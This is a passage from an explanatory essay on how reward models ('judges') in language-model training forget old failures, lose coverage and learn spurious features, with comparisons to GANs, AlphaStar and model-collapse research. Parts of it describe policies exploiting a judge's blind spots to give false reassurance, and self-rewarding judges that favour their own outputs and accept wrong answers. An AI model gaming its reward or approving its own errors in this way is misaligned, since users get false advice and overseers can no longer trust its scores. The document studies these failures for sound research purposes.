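Researchers who evolve programs against one another ran into this problem well before GANs existed. In competitive co-evolution, two populations develop together, and each individual's fitness depends on how well it does against members of the other population. This can produce an arms race in which both sides improve. It can also produce a cycle in which each side loses an old strategy once the other stops exploiting the weakness that strategy protected, and later has to rediscover it.

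In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed saving good individuals from earlier generations in a "hall of fame", so that new individuals would compete against them as well. They tested this and two other techniques on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses. In a common version, the best individual of each generation enters the hall of fame, and the program picks opponents from it at random.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared this version with three alternatives, using simulated robots that chase or flee from one another. They distinguish improvement against current opponents (local progress), past opponents (historical progress) and all possible opponents (global progress). In the table for measuring a judge's forgetting, the diagonal shows only local progress, and the entries below it show historical progress. Measuring global progress would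 require outputs from policies the judge never trained against.

All four methods made progress in the long run, but performance sometimes fell with the plain archive. A version that filled one archive from ten separate populations did significantly better, which suggests that variety among the stored opponents matters. The best method used no archive. It kept 80 robots of each species, trained some of them against a subset of the opponents, and then tested them against all 80. A newly trained robot replaced an existing one only if it did better on this wider test.

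In a final tournament, predators trained with the plain archive averaged 0.28 and those trained with the best method averaged 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1 where predators earn more for faster captures. Prey averaged 0.51 with the plain archive and 0.72 with the best method. These results suggest that an archive may not be enough. They don't measure how much it helps, because Nolfi and Pagliuca did not include a method that trained only against the latest opponents.

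### AlphaStar's league

A comparison that did include such a method comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. An agent that always trains against its current self can learn quickly, but it can also cycle through strategies, because A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore saved copies of their agents during training and used them as opponents in what they called a league (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

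They tested four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the game with one map and one match-up. As an indicator of forgetting, they used the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. They also gave each agent an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess, based on games against a separate set of test agents.

| Opponents during training | Lowest win rate against a past version | Elo rating |
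|---|---|---|
| current self only | 46% | 1,519 |
| all past versions equally | 69% | 1,143 |
| past versions, favouring the hardest to beat | 70% | 1,273 |
| half current self, half hardest past versions | 71% | 1,540 |

The agent that played only its current self had an Elo rating almost as high as the best agent's, but on average it lost more than half its games against the past version that beat it most often. Training against all past versions equally fixed most of this weakness but lowered the agent's rating by 376 Elo points, a gap at which the weaker player normally wins about one game in ten. The agent probably spent too many games beating weak early versions. The half-and-half mixture avoided both problems. For a judge, this suggests that old examples should supplement fresh ones, and that most of the old examples should be hard cases.

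Vinyals and colleagues also added agents called exploiters, which could find new weaknesses in addition to those that training had already uncovered and the saved copies preserved. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and others looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with the first kind and to 1,824 with both.

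### How well does the comparison fit a value judge?

The closest parallel is between a judge and a discriminator, but their correct answers behave differently. Suppose cats make up a share $p$ of the real images and a share $q$ of the fakes. If the discriminator cannot tell real cats from fake ones, the GAN formula rewards it most for giving cats a score of

$$D = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

With $p$ at 10 per cent and $q$ at 30 per cent, the best score for a cat picture is 0.25. If the generator stops making cats, the best score becomes 1. A discriminator that changes its verdict has adapted correctly to the new fakes, even though it now accepts pictures it used to reject. Some of the movement around the ring of clusters may therefore come from the objective itself, and would continue even if the discriminator fit its current data perfectly.

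A judge's correct verdict depends only on the output. Falsely telling the woman that her savings are safe in her brother's restaurant is equally bad advice however often the policy gives it. The better parallel is a discriminator scoring a crude fake that looks like no real image. While the generator produces such fakes, the discriminator should score them near zero. Once the generator stops, nothing in the training data determines their score, and the same is true of a judge's score for an exploit that the policy has abandoned.

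A discriminator and a judge also have different endpoints. A discriminator succeeds by driving the generator to make images that nobody can tell from real ones, and its own accuracy then falls to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues came close to this with human viewers, who picked the real eye pictures with 51.7 per cent accuracy. A judge must still rank a good answer above a mediocre one, even when the policy no longer writes anything terrible. It also can't treat all of the policy's old answers as bad, the way a discriminator can treat all old fakes as fake, because some of those answers were good. An old comparison between answers stays valid, provided the annotator judged it correctly.

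Annotators' labels can be wrong, whereas the labels in a GAN's history buffer are correct by definition. The benefit that Shrivastava and colleagues measured is therefore a best case for reusing old examples. Storage is a much smaller problem for judges, though. A GAN can generate millions of images in a run, but even Meta's collection of human comparisons is small enough to keep.

The discriminators that Thanh-Tung and Tran studied forgot old fakes even though every update included real images, a fixed set of good examples that might seem to give discriminators an advantage over judges. Giving the real images ten times as much weight did improve the generated pictures on CIFAR-10. A judge that keeps training on a stock of excellent human answers may likewise forget how to recognise particular kinds of bad ones.

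In StarCraft, an agent may cycle between strategies even if it forgets nothing, because no single strategy beats all the others. A judge can avoid this if reflective approval ranks answers consistently, because one judge can then be right about all of them. A judge that cycles anyway lacks the capacity or data to learn that ranking, or later training has overwritten what it learned earlier.

The effects are unlikely to be the same size in reward models. Discriminators and the networks in the toy problems started from random weights and often trained against thousands of successive versions of their opponent, whereas reward models start from pretrained language models and go through far fewer rounds.

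There is still a case for testing judges on old exploits, because judges share two conditions with these systems: the same weights determine old and new verdicts, and the opponent responds to the current verdicts. AlphaStar gives the clearest reason to run such tests, since Elo ratings alone barely distinguished its most forgetful agent from its least forgetful one.

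## Does the judge's coverage narrow, and is that model collapse?

Overwriting makes a judge get cases wrong that it once got right. Its coverage can also shrink without overwriting, because annotators label only what the policy still produces.

Suppose that in round 1 the policy falsely tells people their savings are safe in 5 per cent of its answers. Among 2,000 sampled answers, annotators will see about 100 of these, enough to teach the judge to mark them down. Training the policy against that judge then makes the falsehood rarer. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, a sample of 2,000 contains one on average, and the probability that it contains none is

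$$(1 - 0.0005)^{2000} \approx 0.37$$

If a policy gives a falsehood in about one of every 2,000 answers to a certain kind of question, developers would have to sample about 6,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it even once. If the policy answers a million of these questions, it would give the falsehood to about 500 people.

A small difference in the judge's scores is enough to make a failure this rare. If training maximises the judge's score minus $c$ times the KL divergence, and runs to completion, the odds of the falsehood shrink by a factor of $e^{g/c}$, where $g$ is how far the falsehood scores below the policy's other answers. Going from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent means dividing the odds by about 105, which requires $g$ to be 4.7 times $c$, or 0.47 when $c$ is 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.47 corresponds to people preferring the honest answer only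 62 per cent of the time. A gap that small can also nearly eliminate a good answer, such as a worked-out budget, if the judge scores it too low.

With replay, the 100 early labels stay in the training data, so the judge can still recognise falsehoods like those. But replay adds no new examples of them, so the old labels may not cover a subtler version that the policy finds later, such as quoting the restaurant's real takings and drawing the wrong conclusion.

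### How far does a policy narrow over many rounds?

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this loop mathematically. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and a known probability that people prefer each answer to each other one. The policy learns directly from comparisons, without a separate judge. After each round, the new probability of answer $i$ is

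$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta w_t(i)}$$

$w_t(i)$ is the probability that answer $i$ beats a randomly sampled answer. A share $\lambda$ of those samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The update size is $\beta$. Training is meant to keep the policy close to a reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets how far that reference follows the current policy. The reference stays at the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ when $\alpha = 0$ and is always the latest policy when $\alpha = 1$.

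Two answers are enough to show why the reference matters. Suppose people prefer the cautious answer about the restaurant to the warm one 80 per cent of the time. Its $w$ is then 0.3 higher, whatever mixture the developers sample. If $\beta$ is 5 and the original reference gives both answers equal probability, the policy ends up here:

| $\alpha$ | Final log odds of the cautious answer | Final share of the warm answer |
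|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 15 | 0.00003% |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |

In the last row, each round adds 1.5 to the log odds, and the warm answer drops below 0.05 per cent after six rounds, even though one person in five still prefers it.

Chen, He and colleagues proved a general version for preferences that follow a consistent ranking, in which people's preference for one answer over another never weakens as the two get further apart in that ranking. At $\alpha = 1$, all the probability ends up on the top answer, which they call entropy collapse. At lower values of $\alpha$, the policy keeps some variety, but the top answer's guaranteed share rises with $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$.

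The effect of $\lambda$ is less certain than this expression suggests. The full bound also contains a factor of $1-\lambda$, so it does not prove that more sampling from the current policy always means more collapse. A separate theorem about a single round gives some support for that link. It shows that, under certain conditions, sampling more of the highly ranked answers widens the gaps in probability between the best few.

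The policy can also go round in circles if people's preferences do. Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + a$. Starting near an equal mixture of the three, the policy oscillates without settling if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

With $a = 0.3$, $\beta = 5$, $\alpha = 0.6$ and every sample from the current policy, the left side is 1.11, so the policy oscillates. If half the samples come from a fixed source, the left side falls to 0.55.

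For any preferences at all, the policy settles at a single mixture if

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2}\rVert < 1$$

where $P$ is the table of preference probabilities and the double bars denote its largest stretching factor after subtracting one half from every entry. This condition is cautious. In the three-answer example, it requires $\lambda$ to be below about 0.31, although the policy already stops oscillating near the equal mixture at 0.5. A policy that settles can also still be very narrow, as the two-answer table shows.

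To test the theory, Chen, He and colleagues took human ratings from a public dataset called HelpSteer and built tables of preferences among four answers to the same prompt. They obtained 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking, and applied the update 3,000 times to each. Larger values of $\alpha$ or of $\beta\lambda$ generally produced stronger oscillation in the tables with cycles and narrower policies in the others. They varied $\beta$ and $\lambda$ only as a product, so the results don't separate their effects. The 118 tables also don't show how often people's preferences are cyclic, because the researchers picked a rating criterion at random for each pair of answers, which can create cycles by itself.

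These results may not fully apply to a separate judge. The analysis assumes that people's preferences are fixed and known, so no judge can get them wrong or forget them. When the policy collapses, it converges on the answer people like best. The analysis therefore describes how answers drop out of the comparisons, but not how a judge would later score them. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real judge can apply what it learned on one prompt to another.

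Chen, He and colleagues argue that mixing in a varied fixed source cannot stop the policy from narrowing in the long run. But the mixing can still keep rare answers in a judge's training data. If 20 per cent of 2,000 samples come from the round 1 policy, which produced the falsehood 5 per cent of the time, about 20 of those 400 samples will contain it, however narrow the current policy has become.

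### Model collapse

Generative models trained on one another's outputs also lose rare content, which researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have much less variety.

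The simplest example uses a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the numbers most probable. With $n$ numbers, its variance estimate averages $(n-1)/n$ of the true value, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean. The expected variance after $k$ rounds is therefore

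$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^k$$

With 100 numbers and 50 rounds, this is 60.5 per cent of the original.

Correcting the bias does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 when the estimate is unbiased. It shrinks because random gains and losses multiply, so a 20 per cent rise followed by a 20 per cent fall leaves 96 per cent of the starting value. In a typical run with 100 numbers per round, the variance falls by about 40 per cent after 50 rounds, even though a few runs with large increases keep the average across runs at its starting value of 1.

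Larger samples slow this down considerably. With 10,000 numbers per round and maximum-likelihood fitting, the expected variance after 50 rounds is still 99.5 per cent of its original value. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) concludes that collapse could be very slow in practice if the fitting method is close to optimal.

For a list of distinct items, such as kinds of answer, the loss can be permanent. If an item is missing from one sample, a model that exactly copies the sample's proportions gives it zero probability, and no later model can bring it back. An item that starts at 5 per cent will eventually vanish with probability 0.95 or take over completely with probability 0.05. A policy, by contrast, can still produce a falsehood at a rate of 0.05 per cent when the annotators' sample contains no examples of it, and later training can make it common again.

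Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Their error on real text rose, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found that in the experiment as first published in 2023 it levelled off at about 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's.

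When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance got only slightly worse. But they also doubled the number of passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original data.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In most early experiments on model collapse, new data replaced the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each round's synthetic data to everything already collected. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose for every model when they replaced the data each round, but stayed the same or fell when they kept all the data.

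Models trained on accumulated data also had more data, so the researchers tested whether the amount explained the result. They replaced the data each round but increased the amount to match. Error still rose, though more slowly. The original stories therefore helped in a way that more synthetic text did not.

Models that generate molecule shapes gave similar results over eight rounds. For models that generate faces, however, keeping the data only slowed the rise in error, and later faces no longer seemed to include minor details such as glasses. Overall error can therefore grow slowly while some uncommon features vanish.

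Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. The true label for an input $x$ is $x \cdot w^*$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w^*$ from $T$ labelled inputs with $d$ features each. It then predicts new labels for the same inputs, the researchers add fresh noise, and the next model learns from the result. If each set of labels replaces the last, the expected error after $n$ rounds is

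$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

If the labels accumulate, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When the labels accumulate, the noise added in round $i$ affects only one part in $i$ of the data, so it contributes $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these contributions never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64. With 10 features, 111 inputs and a noise variance of 1, the errors are:

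| Rounds | Replace the labels | Replace them with a larger set each round | Keep all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

In the third column, the synthetic set in round $i$ is $i$ times its original size. The error then grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, slowly but without limit. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the analysis of accumulated data beyond linear regression.

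### When does collapse occur?

Researchers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, among them any increase in error, error that grows without limit, loss of variety, and loss of rare data. In one experiment with images of faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that keeping old data prevents collapse.

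A similar difference explains much of the conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which found that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. That paper compares each model with one trained on the same amount of entirely real data. By that standard, the regression that keeps all its labels fails too, because its error never drops below 0.10 however many labels it collects, whereas the same number of real labels would bring the error close to zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also takes the stricter view that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

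Researchers agree more about what makes collapse less likely. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists theoretical results for several classes of model, including Gaussian models and some classifiers, in which mixing clean data into each round reduces collapse. It concludes that collapse tends to occur when training lacks enough natural data. With too little, errors can also spread the distribution out. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the outputs of an image-style generative model gradually dispersed when only 10 per cent of each round's data was fresh and real.

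Generating more data each round can also help, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues, although it takes more compute. In the regression, the amount would have to grow faster than in the third column of the table. If round $i$ used $i^2$ times as many synthetic labels as round 1, the error would stay within the same $\pi^2/6$ limit. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain technical conditions, which Barzilai and Shamir studied in 2025.

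Schaeffer and colleagues think several of the best-known catastrophic scenarios are easy to avoid, but they consider the loss of rare data a real threat. Of their eight definitions of model collapse, the loss of rare data is the closest to a judge's loss of coverage.

### Does a judge with narrow coverage suffer from model collapse?

Retraining resembles model collapse when the previous judge labels the policy's outputs, because its errors become the next judge's training data. If people label the outputs instead, the judge can still lose coverage, but without inheriting any errors from the previous judge's labels.

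In the regression, if developers collect 111 new human labels in each round, every label is centred on the true value instead of on the last model's estimate. The expected error then stays at 0.10 if they discard the old data, and falls to about 0.009 after ten rounds if they keep it.

Those figures depend on the inputs staying equally varied, but policy training tends to reduce their variety. Suppose some answers contain a false reassurance, and this feature occurs independently of the others. With a noise variance of 1, the standard error of the judge's weight on that feature is roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of labelled answers that contain it. The standard error is 0.1 with 100 such answers and 1 with only one. If there are none, the data do not determine the weight.

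This loss of coverage can be serious, but the wrong weight does not create wrong labels for the next judge. If developers found 100 new answers with false reassurances and had people label them, the standard error would immediately return to 0.1. The judge's mistakes still influence the next round because they affect which answers the policy produces and annotators see, but they do not change which answers the annotators prefer.

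The causes of the loss differ too. In the bell-curve example, rare values disappear by chance, whereas a policy stops producing falsehoods because the judge scores them lower, as the developers intended. This becomes a problem only if the judge later becomes unreliable on falsehoods and the policy starts producing them again.

A judge trained on its own verdicts is much closer to the regression setup of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which each model supplies the labels for the next. The effect depends on how developers turn verdicts into labels. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.82 probability of beating answer B. If developers draw the label at random with that probability, the next judge learns roughly the same verdict with some added noise. If they always record A as the winner, the next judge learns to be more confident that A wins, even if the original verdict was wrong.

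A judge's verdicts can also weaken with retraining. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe earlier work on regression with a penalty on large weights, where repeated training on noise-free predictions eventually shrank the predictions to zero. A judge that behaved this way would stop distinguishing between good and bad answers. A judge could also lose a relevant feature entirely. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* investigates whether labels generated by successive models can make a variable-selection step discard inputs that matter, which is a version of this problem.

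Keeping the original human labels may protect such a judge less than it protects the regression. The regression uses the same inputs in every round, so the original labels always cover them. But a judge's early human labels cover answers from the first policy. If a new kind of answer appears in round 6 and only the judge labels it, the $\pi^2/6$ limit does not apply, because there are no human labels for that kind of answer.

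### Does collecting data against a classifier make the data narrower?

Before developers routinely retrained judges on a policy's outputs, researchers tried something similar with simpler models. They paid people to write examples that the current model would get wrong, then trained a new model on them. These experiments give some evidence about whether data collected this way becomes narrower, although none of them involved a policy.

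Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a large randomised study for *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote questions about them. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote questions with no model involved. The researchers trained models on matched sets of about 11,000 or 15,000 questions from each group.

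Training on the questions written to fool a model usually improved accuracy on other questions of that kind but usually reduced it on a broad collection of 12 datasets. The language model BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions instead, and by more than 10 percentage points on six. On one set of biomedical questions, BERT answered 35.1 per cent exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5 per cent after training on those that had fooled it.

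A possible reason is that the two sets contained different kinds of questions. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers had little reason to ask about them. Cases that a judge already handles well can similarly disappear from its new training data.

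Models usually did better when the researchers trained them on a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to fool BERT, including failed attempts, than when trained only on the successful ones. On the biomedical questions, BERT's score rose from 23.5 to 30.3 per cent.

A longer experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. In each round, workers wrote 550 sentences about ten paragraphs. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data so far. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without a model.

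Training on ordinary sentences gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but by round 20, training on sentences that workers wrote to fool the retrained model gave better accuracy. On a test set written by experts, it led to 26 per cent fewer errors than training on the ordinary sentences. The sentences written to fool the model were also more varied, with 25,600 different pairs of adjacent words, compared with 23,300 in an equal-sized sample of ordinary sentences. A different type of model also did best when trained on them, so the benefit was not limited to the model the workers had tried to fool.

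The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and ordinary data were also ahead early in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues. The 26 per cent improvement was on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. Many rounds of collection made the data broader within that small domain, but on two outside test sets all three kinds of data gave similar accuracy, and none clearly improved on the starting model.

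The favourable result depends on two conditions that may not hold for a judge. First, the researchers kept all the earlier data, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if each round had replaced the last. Second, the variety came from about 120 workers, each asked to write ten different sentences at a time. A policy can find a judge's mistakes too, but training pushes its answers towards whichever exploit scores best, so its samples are likely to be less varied than the workers' sentences.

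## How does a judge become fitted to the policy's quirks?

Even when annotators label every comparison correctly, the judge can learn the wrong reasons for their choices. It learns nothing about a trait's value from comparisons in which both answers have that trait. If a trait usually appears in the better answer, the judge may reward the trait instead of whatever made the answer better.

### Traits that both answers share

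Suppose a judge's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, as it was for the judge with two weights. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \sum_k w_k\,\big(x_k(A) - x_k(B)\big)$$

If annotators choose A, and the judge gave that choice a probability of $P$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes weight $k$ by

$$\eta\,(1-P)\,\big(x_k(A) - x_k(B)\big)$$

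When both answers have a trait to the same degree, the last bracket is zero and the weight doesn't change. Suppose every answer to the woman with savings now opens by praising her loyalty to her brother. Annotators may find the praise manipulative, but they can't show this by choosing between two answers that both contain it. The weight also doesn't change when neither answer has the trait, which is how a judge comes to miss rare failures.

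A weight that no comparison supports can also fade. Say the judge learned a penalty of −2 for false reassurance, and the policy then stopped giving any. If regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero to prevent overfitting, removes 0.1 per cent of the penalty at each step, and no example restores it, after 1,000 steps the penalty is

$$-2 \times 0.999^{1000} \approx -0.74$$

A false answer that gains 1 point from its extra warmth would at first score 1 point below an honest one. If current comparisons keep the weight on warmth steady, the false answer matches the honest one's score after about 693 steps and exceeds it by 0.26 points after 1,000.

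The rate in this example is high for a large model. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, removes a fraction of each weight at each step, equal to the learning rate times a coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1, 1,000 steps would only shrink the penalty from −2 to −1.998. Cancellation is exact only in a simple judge like this one. In a neural network, a trait can affect the two scores differently depending on the rest of each answer, so training can still raise or lower the trait's value.

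Answers become more alike over several rounds of training, at least when one model both writes and scores them. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write several answers, score them, and train on the best and worst. The quality gap between the best and worst answers, as scored by a separate model, shrank by a factor of nine. The researchers also proved that the training signal from a pair vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

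Their remedy takes the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. It takes the preferred answer from a temporary, further-trained model if that model produces a better one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 29.4 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The same model trained with ordinary self-rewarding won 19.7 per cent.

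These figures measure how well the model writes, so they don't show whether it became a better judge. Old answers can also create a new problem in a judge's training data. If the rejected answer usually comes from the old model, any trait that differs between the two models' answers, such as length, will tend to correlate with quality.

### Quirks that accompany better answers

Suppose the policy's sound answers about the restaurant all open with a question and its unsound ones don't. Annotators compare ten pairs, each with one sound and one unsound answer, and choose the sound answer nine times. To match that rate, the judge must score sound answers $\log 9$, or about 2.2, higher than unsound ones. Soundness and the opening question always occur together, so the comparisons determine only the sum of their contributions to the score.

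If both weights start at zero and both features are equally large, training gives each a contribution of 1.1. But a judge may detect an opening question more easily than sound advice. If the soundness feature is half as large as the question feature, soundness contributes 0.44 and the question 1.76. The table shows the chance each judge gives the first answer in a pair. Only the pair in the first row appears in the training data.

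| First answer against second | Annotators | Judge with equal features | Judge that detects questions more easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound with question, unsound without | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| sound without question, unsound with | 90% | 50% | 21% |
| sound with question, unsound with | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| sound with question, sound without | 50% | 75% | 85% |

Both judges fit their training data perfectly, but one would usually prefer bad advice that opens with a question to good advice that doesn't. Ten more comparisons like those in the second row would correct both judges, if annotators again chose the sound answer in nine of them and training ran to completion. The only weights that fit both sets are 2.2 for soundness and 0 for the opening question. The policy won't produce those comparisons if its sound answers always open with a question, so developers would have to edit answers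 or get them from another source.

Once policy training has made every answer open with a question, the new comparisons look like the third row. Both answers get the same credit for the question, so it cancels, and a judge trained only on these comparisons learns to give soundness its full 2.2. The judge grades the current answers correctly but still gives questions undeserved credit, because its data contains no comparison that would correct this.

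Replay helps here because the old comparisons imply that soundness and the question together contribute 2.2, and the new ones imply that soundness alone contributes 2.2. The question must therefore contribute nothing. This assumes that annotators are equally reliable in both sets. If the later answers were harder to tell apart and annotators chose the sound one only 75 per cent of the time, the same calculation would attribute half of the 2.2 to the question.

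Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training can amplify a bias that tends to appear in higher-quality responses, because comparisons record which response is better but not why.

ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins is a harmless example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward meant to encourage playful language in the "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions.

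The habit also spread to outputs generated without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many creature words in the demonstration data it later used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. In this case, a reward favoured a quirk and training spread it, but this doesn't show that a judge changed across rounds. OpenAI describes reusing outputs in the policy's training data and mentions preference data only as another possible route.

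### A model that judged its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested whether a model could train itself as a judge without new human labels. It started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained it briefly on answers that people had ranked, and then ran four rounds of self-training.

In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Acting as judge, it scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale and averaged the scores. The model then trained as a writer on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, with an adjustment to stop answers from getting longer.

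In the first two rounds, the same model also acted as a meta-judge. For each prompt, it took the answer whose scores varied most and compared its judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The highest- and lowest-rated judgements formed a pair for training the model to judge. The last two rounds trained the model only to write answers.

| Round | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with GPT-4 on the original Llama model's answers | Agreement with people on human-ranked answers |
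|---|---|---|---|
| before round 1 | 25.5% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 61.6% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 64.5% | 63.0% |

The win rates are adjusted for answer length. To measure agreement with GPT-4, the researchers had the judge pick the best and worst of seven answers, then checked whether GPT-4 ranked that pair the same way. The model's writing improved in every round, but by round 4 its judgments agreed with people's only about as well as they had at the start. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that the decline after round 2 probably came from differences between the model's answers and the human ones.

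Training the model to judge does not fully explain its rising agreement with GPT-4 either. A comparison model trained only as a writer reached 64.4 per cent agreement by round 4, almost the same as the full method. On a separate set of 170 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked in advance, the full method agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4 per cent and the writer-only model on 53.0 per cent. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

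The meta-judge also developed strong biases. After one round of training, it preferred the judgement with the higher score in 98 per cent of cases, up from 63 per cent. When two judgements gave the same score, it preferred the one it read first in 88 per cent of cases, up from 48 per cent. The researchers had tried to correct for position bias, but they report that it persisted and hindered further improvement in round 3.

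The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the scale stops at 5, a general rise in scores brings the scores of good answers closer together. If two answers scored 4.8 and 4.2, raising both by half a point would leave them at 5.0 and 4.7, half as far apart. At first the judge made some finer distinctions, giving scores such as 4.75 despite instructions to use whole numbers. But the researchers found that overall it became worse at telling responses apart and improved only a little on responses it had not written.

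### What later work on self-trained judges changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure these failures more directly and tend to add a check that doesn't rely on the model's own verdicts. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to favour their own outputs and that self-rewarding training strengthens this preference.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using their own verdicts as the reward, with their usual reasoning suppressed. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while a hidden check against the correct answers showed that accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the candidate's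 answer still in view.

Using this stricter judge as the training reward kept wrong answers from passing throughout self-play. The method works when the judge can solve the problem and compare two results. It would be harder to apply to the woman's question, because advice that differs from the judge's own could still be good.

Other methods reward a model for agreeing with itself. Suppose it answers a problem ten times, giving the same wrong number seven times, the right one twice and another wrong one once. A reward for matching the majority goes to the seven shared mistakes but not to the two correct answers, so nine of the ten answers are scored wrongly. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that errors like these accumulate in training and are increasingly rewards for wrong answers.

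In controlled tests, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding the same amount of reward from correct ones. Overall, rewards from a judging process depended less on the policy's confidence, but they could still be closely tied to it when answers were wrong.

Tan and colleagues estimated rewards from several different models and gave less weight to answers the models disagreed on. Their method performed 6.2 per cent better than the best self-rewarding method they tested and came within 3.6 per cent of training with verified answers. But if most of the models share a mistake, the combined vote will still reward it.

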